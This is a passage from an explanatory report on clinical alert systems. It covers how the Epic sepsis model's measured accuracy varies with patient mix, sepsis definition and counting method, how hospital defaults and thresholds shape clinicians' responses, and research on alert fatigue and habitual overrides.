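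That drop matters to ward staff because the patients who raise the model's measured performance have already left. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity caught 69% of sepsis cases, but 36% of all patients reached it. The model also discriminated best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal vital signs. A similar effect may explain part of the difference among the four systems in the 2026 validation. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROCs were highest, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, while such patients stayed considerably longer at Michigan and Oregon.

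Age has a comparable effect. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, using one threshold for all adults. Among patients over 69, the model wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis. Among those under 34, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% but missed 65% of the sepsis cases. The overall specificity of 88% describes neither group. A nurse on a geriatric ward would have good reason to think the alert fires too often, while a nurse on a maternity ward would have good reason to think it hardly ever fires.

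The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. The Mass General Brigham team scored the same predictions against three definitions: Sepsis-3, the computable form of SEP-1, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to count cases nationally.

| Definition | Share of encounters | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
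| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs in this table are for thresholds that favour catching cases; the Sepsis-3 threshold caught 82% of them. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC of the three definitions, but its PPV is well below that of Sepsis-3 because it counts fewer than half as many patients as septic. A vendor and a critic could therefore quote accurate figures from this table that seem to describe different products.

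Version 1's alerts rose 43% across 24 US hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospitals had fewer patients at the time because they had cancelled elective surgery, according to Michigan Medicine, so alerts per patient rose by more than 43%. If patient numbers had fallen by a third, for example, alerts per patient would have more than doubled.

Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause organ failure and some patients with it met the definition of sepsis. Still, the same number of staff had to handle more alerts during an emergency. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that version 1 discriminated about equally well in patients with and without COVID-19, even though it raised alerts at very different rates in the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might therefore not have noticed the sharp rise in alerts.

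### Counting patients or counting predictions

Suppose a woman meets the definition of sepsis 20 hours after she arrives. The model scores her every 15 minutes, or 80 times, and four scores between the sixth and seventh hours are above the alert threshold. An analyst who counts patients records one success, with 13 or 14 hours of warning. An analyst who counts predictions and checks whether sepsis followed within four hours records four false alerts, plus 16 misses from the last four hours. If the second analyst instead checks whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay, the four alerts are correct, but the other 76 scores are misses.

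Michigan's results follow this pattern. Version 2 had a sensitivity of 60% when counted by patient. When counted by prediction, its sensitivity was 25% with a four-hour window and 19% with a window as long as the hospital stay, although a larger share of its alerts counted as correct with the longer window.

The contrast is sharpest at Tufts, where Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when counting by patient and 0.62 when counting by prediction with an eight-hour window. They argue that counting by patient is biased. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarm. For a patient without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner (their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with sepsis), so they have less time to set off a false alarm.

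When the team simulated silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, which silences the alerts that would have come at the right time. The result matters because silencing is the standard remedy for too many alerts, but it comes from a preprint about one health system that had not trained the model on its own patients.

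The gap between Tufts and Mass General Brigham is harder to explain. Both counted by prediction with an eight-hour window, and Mass General Brigham's AUROC was 0.84. Local training probably accounts for some of the difference, and the method of calculating AUROC may account for more. Tuttle's team compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours, then averaged the results. Pooling scores from all hours instead raises the AUROC because the model scores patients higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs. Those higher scores do little to help a clinician tell which of two new arrivals is sick.

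Counting by patient leaves out the repeated alerts a nurse sees, while counting by prediction overstates them. The 21 to 35 alerts per case that Wong and colleagues report for a 12-hour window are scores above the threshold, which a hospital must "manage or silence". A patient whose score stays high for eight hours contributes 32 of them, but her nurse would get one message if the hospital silenced the repeats. With a window covering the whole stay, there are between 4 and 8 alerts per case. This figure is more useful to a hospital that uses the alert to put patients on a watch list, and the 12-hour figure is more useful when someone must decide now whether to treat.

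### Alerts that echo clinicians' suspicions

A doctor suspects an infection at 3:00 pm and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and version 1 uses antibiotics as an input. At 3:20 the patient's score rises and an alert appears. At 4:00 a laboratory result completes the formal definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation would credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected infection 20 minutes before the alert. The emergency doctor at Duke, who got calls an hour after ordering blood cultures, had noticed the same thing with a different model.

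Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from cases like this. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen) as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. For 85% of the septic patients, this order came before they met the definition of sepsis. The team then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

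| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Once the researchers removed the scores that came after clinicians had acted, version 1 did no better than chance. Blood cultures made the most difference of the four orders. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". This weakens Epic's claim that the model finds patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss, because the data on those patients would contain no such suspicion.

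Copying clinicians explains only part of the decline. The record also contains less data early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the definition. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Version 1, so more than half of Version 1's decline may reflect the difficulty of predicting early with little data. The test also put both models at some disadvantage because it used each patient's highest score. Septic patients often had only a few hours of scores before the first order, while many others had days in which to reach a high score.

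Version 2 does much better on this kind of test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the four systems. Among correctly flagged patients, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any suspicion. Version 1 did worse on the same patients in the same test, so differences in method don't fully explain the improvement.

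At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers dropped scores from after the lactate test. It did not fall when they dropped scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but that check was less informative. Their version of Sepsis-3 already dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so there was little left to drop.

This does not necessarily mean that version 2 was relying on the suspicion of whoever ordered the lactate. Another measure of precision also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restricted sample contained a larger share of septic patients and fewer easy cases. In the other study, the AUROC of the four systems fell by at most 0.02 with the cutoff at lactate. Version 2 appears to give some real early warning, though it still uses medication and procedure records, which may partly reflect clinicians' suspicion.

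### How a live alert changes the evidence about itself

A live alert can prompt the same cultures and antibiotics that researchers later use to identify septic patients. For example, an alert might fire for a man whose kidneys are failing because of heart disease. His doctor is unsure whether he has sepsis, so she orders a culture and starts antibiotics to be safe. He gets two doses, the minimum that the 2026 validation required, before the culture comes back negative. Because his kidneys are also failing, he now meets the definition of sepsis, and the false alert is counted as correct.

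A few such cases can noticeably inflate a model's measured performance. At Michigan, version 2 wrongly flagged 163 patients per 1,000. If the alert had caused eight of them to meet the definition in this way, true alerts would have risen from 25 to 33 per 1,000, and PPV from 13% to nearly 18%, with no improvement in the model.

The steady sepsis rates that reassured Wong and colleagues are evidence against inflation on that scale. Eight extra cases per 1,000 would have raised Michigan's rate by a fifth, an increase that someone comparing the rates would probably notice. Two extra cases per 1,000 would be easy to miss, but they would raise PPV by only about one percentage point. Comparing the rates also cannot detect any inflation that version 1's alerts had already caused.

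Results from hospitals that hid the scores from clinicians are more reassuring. At Tufts, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5% at a sensitivity of 62%. At Mass General Brigham, it had an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. Both results fall within the range from the four live systems. Because the hospitals and their patients differ, this comparison cannot rule out a modest effect from the alerts, but the live results would be hard to explain as mainly a product of them.

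Alerts can also bias the figures in the opposite direction, making a model look less accurate than it is. If a nurse responds to an alert and prompt antibiotics stop an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the correct alert is counted as false. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call such actions "confounding medical interventions" and demonstrate their effect using a simulation they first published in 2025, run on data from an existing hospital model. When the model flagged an untreated patient, the simulation set one probability that the patient would receive treatment and another that the treatment would prevent the bad outcome. As both probabilities rose, the model's measured AUROC fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital relying on such figures might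 therefore retire an effective alert.

They propose correcting for this by estimating how many outcomes the alerts prevented and adding those back. If Michigan's alerts had prevented five cases of sepsis per 1,000 encounters, the observed 25 true alerts among 188 would become 30, and PPV would rise from 13% to 16%. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

Applying the method to a sepsis alert would be difficult. The hospital needs a sound estimate of how much the treatment reduces the outcome, and getting one from routine records requires assuming that the records include every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes. Antibiotics can prevent sepsis, but they are also part of its definition. The two biases can therefore operate on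 the same ward in the same week, and a stable sepsis rate could mean that neither is present or that they roughly cancel out.

Ansari and colleagues consider the simpler solution of withholding the alerts for a random sample of patients and measuring accuracy in that group. They note the ethical objection that clinicians may by then regard the alert as part of standard care. Measuring patient outcomes instead avoids that objection, but if outcomes don't improve, the cause may be a poor model, clinicians who distrust it, or a lack of effective treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) nonetheless argue for judging models by their effect on decisions and patients as well as by accuracy, because an accurate model can still do harm.

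## How default settings steer clinicians

A model's accuracy determines how many of its alerts are wrong. Clinicians' responses to those alerts depend partly on settings chosen in advance. The vendor designs the model, but the hospital usually chooses most of what a nurse or doctor notices, within the options the record software offers.

| Setting | Who usually chooses it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
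| Threshold | The hospital, often starting from the vendor's suggestion | How many alerts staff get and how many cases the model misses |
| Recipient | The hospital | Who has to judge the alert, and how well that person knows the patient |
| Interruptive or passive display | The hospital | Whether staff can carry on working without responding |
| Silencing period | The hospital | How soon the same patient can trigger another alert |
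| Listed reasons for declining | The hospital | What clinicians can record, and how fast they can get past the alert |
| Preselected orders | The hospital | Which treatment takes the fewest clicks |

### Why hospitals cannot copy each other's thresholds

Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. That suggestion can work as a default, because a hospital without analysts to test other values on its own patients may well keep 25.

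In the 2026 validation, the cutoff score that caught 60% of septic patients before they met the definition of sepsis ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, even after local tuning. One likely reason is that 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding infections that patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital.

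Suppose Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37. At Michigan's own threshold, the model catches 25 of the 41 septic patients in every 1,000 encounters, misses 16 and raises 163 false alerts. At 37, it would raise fewer alerts and miss more cases, with the size of both changes depending on how many patients have a highest score between 14 and 36. If that were true of about half of the 25 and three-quarters of the 163 (invented figures), the model would miss 28 septic patients and wrongly flag 41 others. PPV would rise from 13% to 24%. A manager who tracked only PPV and the number of alerts would think the change had worked, and would overlook the 12 additional missed patients.

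If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but raise many more alerts. The Mass General Brigham study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, gives an idea of how many more. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 212 of every 1,000 encounters and caught 24 of the 29 with sepsis. At the higher threshold that caught 60% of cases, it flagged about 88 and caught about 18. Staff using the lower threshold would therefore have to assess roughly 20 extra patients for each extra case caught.

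A threshold chosen for one version of a model can also be wrong for another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists validations of version 1 at thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. Both versions score patients from 0 to 100, so a hospital could easily keep its old threshold after switching to version 2. At Mass General Brigham, a fifth of encounters reached 9 on version 2, so any of those lower thresholds would have flagged more.

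Even within one health system, a single alert threshold may not suit all patients. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

### A children's intensive care unit and its unfinished forms

C.S. Mott Children's Hospital at the University of Michigan built its own sepsis alert, so it chose every setting. The alert adds up points for abnormal or changing vital signs. After running it in the background, the hospital set the threshold at 28 points for ordinary wards and 32 for intensive care, where abnormal vital signs are more common. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) examined how the alert worked in intensive care over two winters.

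When a child reaches 32 points, the bedside nurse has to fill in a seven-question form. A score of four out of ten makes the software page the doctor or nurse practitioner, who meets the nurse at the bedside. A nurse who is extremely concerned can reach four with that answer alone. If the nurse has not finished the form within 15 minutes, the software notifies the nurse in charge of the shift and repeats the message every 15 minutes.

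In the first winter, 895 alerts led to 503 completed forms and 40 bedside meetings. A year later, 925 alerts led to 532 forms and 12 meetings. Sending the alert to the nurse first spared doctors at least 95% of the alerts but took a good deal of nursing time. Of the 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who answered a survey, 82% complained that the meeting usually came after the team had already recognised sepsis, but 44% said it led to changes in care. The drop in meetings may mean that fewer children had sepsis, or that nurses had learned that a low score makes the alert go away.

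How long an alert stayed silent depended on the nurse's answer:

- "I'm not the patient's nurse" silenced it for 5 minutes.
- "I need more time" silenced it for 20 minutes.
- A completed form with a low score silenced it for 6 hours.
- A bedside meeting that confirmed suspected sepsis silenced it for 48 hours.

If the nurse left the form unfinished, the alert kept coming back. Repeats made up 54% of alerts in the first winter and 51% in the second.

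Mott's rule sensibly ties a long silence to someone having assessed the child, whereas an automatic silence starts whether or not anybody has looked at the patient. But the rule also gives a busy nurse a reason to enter low scores quickly, because low scores silence the alert for six hours, while an honest "I need more time" silences it for only 20 minutes. Sears and colleagues do not report that nurses did this, though they warn that fatigue could lead nurses to close or skip alerts inappropriately. The form also had no option for a child who was already being treated for sepsis or receiving end-of-life care.

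Many of the false alarms came from routine care, mostly respiratory treatment, which triggered 15% of the alerts in the first winter and 12% in the second. Suctioning a child's airway, for example, can raise the heart rate, and a 20% rise adds points toward an alert. In one case, a therapist using a vest that shakes the chest to loosen mucus confirmed a recorded heart rate of 531. Having the software ignore readings taken during treatment would be better than raising the threshold, which would also delay alerts for children who were deteriorating.

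### Interruption and the reasons on the list

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an interruptive alert in 15 primary care clinics. The alert recommended starting a drug or raising the dose for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor could not continue without accepting it, deferring it or choosing a reason for overriding it. The alert fired 1,243 times in a year. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6%.

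The researchers wrote the list of reasons doctors could choose from. Doctors chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" for 23% of all alerts, "will review chart" for 15% and "will discuss with patient" for 14%. The only other choices were "will order different dose" and "other". Samal and colleagues infer that the doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. That may often be true, but the list makes it hard to tell, because a doctor who thought the recommendation was wrong had no option for saying so, and a doctor in a hurry could get past the alert by picking any reason.

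The 98 comments that doctors typed show their objections in more detail. Some patients had reacted badly to the drug before, some had normal blood pressure at home, and one, according to the doctor, did not have kidney disease. Other doctors wrote that a specialist was managing the patient, which means the alert had gone to the wrong person. One complained that they had not met the patient yet. Doctors could defer an alert without giving a reason, and in 18 of the 182 deferrals the doctor deferred again at the next visit.

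The alert worked despite its high override rate. In the randomised trial that the study was part of, doctors ordered the recommended treatment for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 34.6% in the comparison group, and blood pressure fell more in the alert group. Many doctors evidently dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment from another screen. For example, a doctor who clicked "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", repeated it and then prescribed the drug would count as having overridden the alert.

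The trial can't show whether the interruption was necessary, because the comparison group saw no alert of any kind. A passive notice might have worked as well and annoyed doctors less, or they might have ignored it.

### Preselected orders and why they work

A default is the option that applies unless someone actively chooses another. Defaults in ordinary prescribing screens can change what doctors do without any alert. Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's health system used to choose from one list of brand-name and generic drugs. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* describes how the health system began showing only generics unless the doctor asked for the full list. Generic prescribing rose from about 75% to over 98%, and the increase had lasted two and a half years later. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports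 that, after a change to the default, the share of prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, that were for a 90-day supply rose from 70.7% to 91.7%.

These before-and-after comparisons can make a default look responsible for changes that were happening anyway. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York. Half of the sites got a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, replacing one that was usually 30 or blank. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54% at those sites and from 28% to 36% at the others. After adjustment, the default accounted for 7.6 percentage points, or about half of the rise at the sites that got it.

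The default had a much smaller effect on opioids than on generics, probably because doctors have stronger views about how much pain relief a patient needs than about which company makes a pill. Even with the new default, 46% of prescriptions were for more than 10 tablets. Overall, the default did not significantly increase repeat opioid prescriptions. But in an exploratory analysis, its effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 percentage points greater for the most tightly controlled opioids than for the others, so 10 tablets may have been too few for some patients.

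One of three common explanations for why defaults work is that accepting what is already on the screen takes less effort than changing it. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* found that a new default markedly reduced the keystrokes needed for a prescription that followed national recommendations. The default significantly changed prescribing only at the site where few prescriptions had followed those recommendations before.

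Defaults also work through inertia, because people leave a setting alone when nothing prompts them to reconsider it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* describes the clearest evidence, a study at a hospital that wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a transfusion. They did so for 7% of patients before the hospital changed the default, 59.4% afterwards and 7.5% once it changed the default back. If the default had persuaded doctors that the test was worthwhile, some should have kept ordering it. At a hospital in Bristol, clinicians had already intended to use less starch, a type of intravenous fluid. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013) report in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* that average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient after the hospital removed starch from one template, although doctors could still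 order it elsewhere in the system.

The last explanation is implied endorsement, meaning that clinicians take the preset option as the hospital's advice. This is plausible, especially for junior staff, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report that opioid prescribing fell after one emergency department removed its default, and suggest that a preset quantity may lead prescribers to give more than they would otherwise think necessary. Effort and inertia explain this result as well as implied endorsement does, and Bachhuber and colleagues cite two earlier studies of removing defaults that had mixed results.

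The kidney-disease alert also had preselected orders for the drug and a blood test. (The paper's abstract lists an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist as preselected too, but its methods section lists it as optional.) Yet doctors placed the blood test order from only 28% of alerts and signed a third of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test order. They signed 33–39% of the orders they placed for starting the two main types of drug, and 12–14% of the orders for changing the dose. Nobody signed a consultation order.

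Preselection probably had so little effect here because the alert appeared when doctors opened a chart. Dismissing it was the quickest way to see the chart, and accepting it only put the orders in a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. When a doctor is writing a prescription, by contrast, accepting the default is the quickest way to finish.

Some of the few orders that doctors did sign were mistakes. In four cases, a patient told the doctor about a drug the doctor had apparently ordered by accident. One patient found a blood pressure drug on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it.

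### An alert that doctors could not simply close

The strongest setting is a hard stop, which blocks an order until the clinician changes it or gets permission. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a near hard stop for prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the near hard stop worked.

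The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the new alert or the existing practice, a warning call from a pharmacist. The alert called the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To get past it, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

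The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group. In the comparison group, where the software recorded when an alert would have appeared, the figure was 13.5%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end.

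The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it as a preventive treatment did not get it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Only 52 patients in the hard-stop group had prescriptions that triggered an alert, so these four were about one in 13. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the risk serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group.

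The trial's main measure counted it as a desired response even when a doctor gave up on an antibiotic that her patient needed. The researchers also did not establish how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. It does show that a hard stop can greatly change prescribing, including for patients who are exceptions to the rule.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". He considered one suitable for preventing a doctor from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The rule against doing so has almost no exceptions, so a hard stop would rarely overrule a doctor who was right.

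Most sepsis alerts are wrong, so if doctors had to treat every flagged patient, they would mainly treat people without sepsis. Letting doctors dismiss the alerts easily is much safer for those patients, but it also makes it easy to dismiss correct alerts without thinking.

As a compromise, a hospital can require an assessment but leave the treatment decision to the clinician, as Mott did with its form. This is a better use of compulsion, but it takes time. Mott's nurses completed about 13 forms for each bedside meeting in the first winter and about 44 in the second. A nurse who has filled in dozens of forms that didn't lead to a meeting may stop thinking about her answers.

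## How repeated alerts wear down attention

As alerts pile up, clinicians may respond less because they receive too much information to pick out what matters (overload) or because they have seen an alert so often that they stop noticing it (desensitisation). Sending fewer useless alerts should relieve overload, but reducing desensitisation requires retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

### Overload or desensitisation

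Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of New York health centres. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as those for vaccines or diabetes tests, and about 1,000 drug interaction and allergy warnings.

If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient within a year. The researchers could not review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts.

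Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference. These are relative falls, so one more reminder per visit would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder and a 14% rate, she accepts 0.56. On these figures, the extra reminder adds work and slightly reduces the total she acts on.

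To test desensitisation, Ancker's team followed six newly launched reminders and looked for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed that pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence against desensitisation, because six reminders is a small sample and clinicians who already got thousands a year may have been tired of new ones from the first day. The team also cites an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

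A later study suggests that past exposure to alerts in general does matter. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed one passive alert about depression screening through 55,649 visits at UCLA's clinics. At first, doctors responded to it in 50–60% of visits each month. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts in those visits doubled, and the response rate gradually fell over the following months.

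Doctors who had seen more than 720 non-drug alerts in the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding to the depression alert than those who had seen fewer than 125. If the less exposed doctors responded 38% of the time, the more exposed ones would have responded about 19% of the time. The result held when the researchers controlled for stable differences between doctors, so it doesn't just reflect some doctors disliking alerts. The depression alert was also getting older, but the response rate had been steady for more than a year before the other alerts increased, so its age alone is an unlikely cause.

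Ancker and colleagues cite an influential early review that compared studies and found no relationship between how many alerts clinicians got and what share they overrode. Such comparisons mix hospitals with very different alerts, which could hide an effect within each hospital.

### When ignoring an alert makes sense

A clinician should check an alert when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the benefit of acting on a true one, exceeds the cost of checking:

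chance that the alert is true × benefit of acting > cost of checking

Suppose a sepsis alert has a positive predictive value of 13%, as version 2 of Epic's model did at Michigan, and catching a case of sepsis early is worth 100 points. The expected benefit of checking an alert is then 0.13 × 100, or 13 points. On a quiet shift, a five-minute check takes the nurse away from other work worth 5 points, so she should check.

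On a busy shift, the same five minutes would keep a patient with chest pain waiting, so the loss from checking rises to 20 points. The expected benefit is still 13 points, so she should dismiss the alert. Checking becomes worthwhile when the PPV exceeds the loss divided by the benefit of checking a true alert, which is 5% on the quiet shift and 20% on the busy one. The points are invented, and nurses don't do this calculation at the bedside, but the example shows how two nurses can respond differently to identical alerts and both be right.

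The benefit also depends on whether the clinician already knows what the alert reports. Of the septic patients whom version 1 flagged at Michigan, only 22% had not received timely antibiotics. If the same were true here, the chance that an alert is both correct and useful would be 13% × 22%, or about 3%. The expected benefit would be 3 points, so checking wouldn't be worthwhile even on the quiet shift.

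People do not seem to follow this rule closely. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

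If staff can't tell alarms apart, and the effort of checking one and the harm of missing a true one stay the same, then either every alarm is worth checking or none is. When most alarms are false, matching the share checked to the share that are true wastes effort and still misses most true alarms. In Michigan, 25 of 188 flagged patients, or 13%, were true cases. Staff who checked a random 13% of the flagged patients would see about 24 of them and find about three true cases. Nurses should do better than random checking, because what they know about their patients helps them choose which alerts to check.

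### How a reasonable policy becomes a habit

A busy nurse might decide to dismiss sepsis alerts quickly unless something about the patient worries her. This is sensible as long as she keeps asking herself whether anything does, but she gets little reason to. Each dismissal saves her time at once, while the harm from a mistaken one may appear hours later, on someone else's shift. With a PPV of 13%, ten dismissals in a row have a 25% chance of including no true alert. Even if one was true, a doctor may have recognised the sepsis anyway.

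When the ward is quiet again, checking uses only 5 points, but by then she may be clicking without thinking. She now dismisses true alerts as readily as false ones.

In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) looked for this process at a hospital campus in Singapore. An alert asked doctors to consider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, which can cause infection. They could order its removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert until they next opened the chart. From the day the hospital introduced the alert, the researchers recorded 66,049 alerts to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed 91.2% of them. The doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth.

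The team estimated the strength of each doctor's habit with a formula from psychology:

new habit strength = old strength + learning rate × (latest action − old strength)

The latest action counts as 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.05, a doctor who starts at 0 and dismisses 20 alerts in a row reaches 0.64. After 60 dismissals she reaches 0.95, and acting on the next alert lowers this only to 0.91. In this model, an occasional considered response does little to weaken an established habit of dismissing alerts.

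A one-standard-deviation increase in habit strength was associated with 64–81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. This held for every rank of doctor, from interns to specialists.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that habit caused the dismissals. A doctor who had the same good reason to dismiss every alert would also get a high habit score. A quick click doesn't prove inattention either, because people need little time to read a message they have already seen many times. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

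Repeated alerts also inflate the 91% dismissal rate. The average patient triggered about 35 alerts and doctors acted on about three of them, so many patients may have had their catheter reviewed even though doctors dismissed most of their alerts. The best evidence of automatic clicking is that doctors dismissed 13% of all alerts in under a second, though some of those doctors may have seen the same message about the same patient minutes earlier.

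### Medication alerts, the longest-studied case

Prescribing software can warn a doctor before an order goes through if the drug interacts with another or the patient is allergic to it. The early review that Ancker's team cites put override rates at 49–96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found nearly the same range, 46–96%.

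For drug interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. The latest estimate is 79.8%, from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The two teams pooled different studies, so the lower figure does not show that alerts or doctors have improved. Rates in the studies O'Sullivan's team reviewed ranged from 55% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

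The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varies even more. The 2020 review gives these ranges:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky in kidney disease | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky in old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors override allergy alerts about as often as kidney alerts, but their allergy overrides are more often appropriate. Two outpatient studies show a similar contrast between drug-interaction alerts and kidney alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care prescribers overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the share may be different for prescribers overall.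 In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers judged only 29% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

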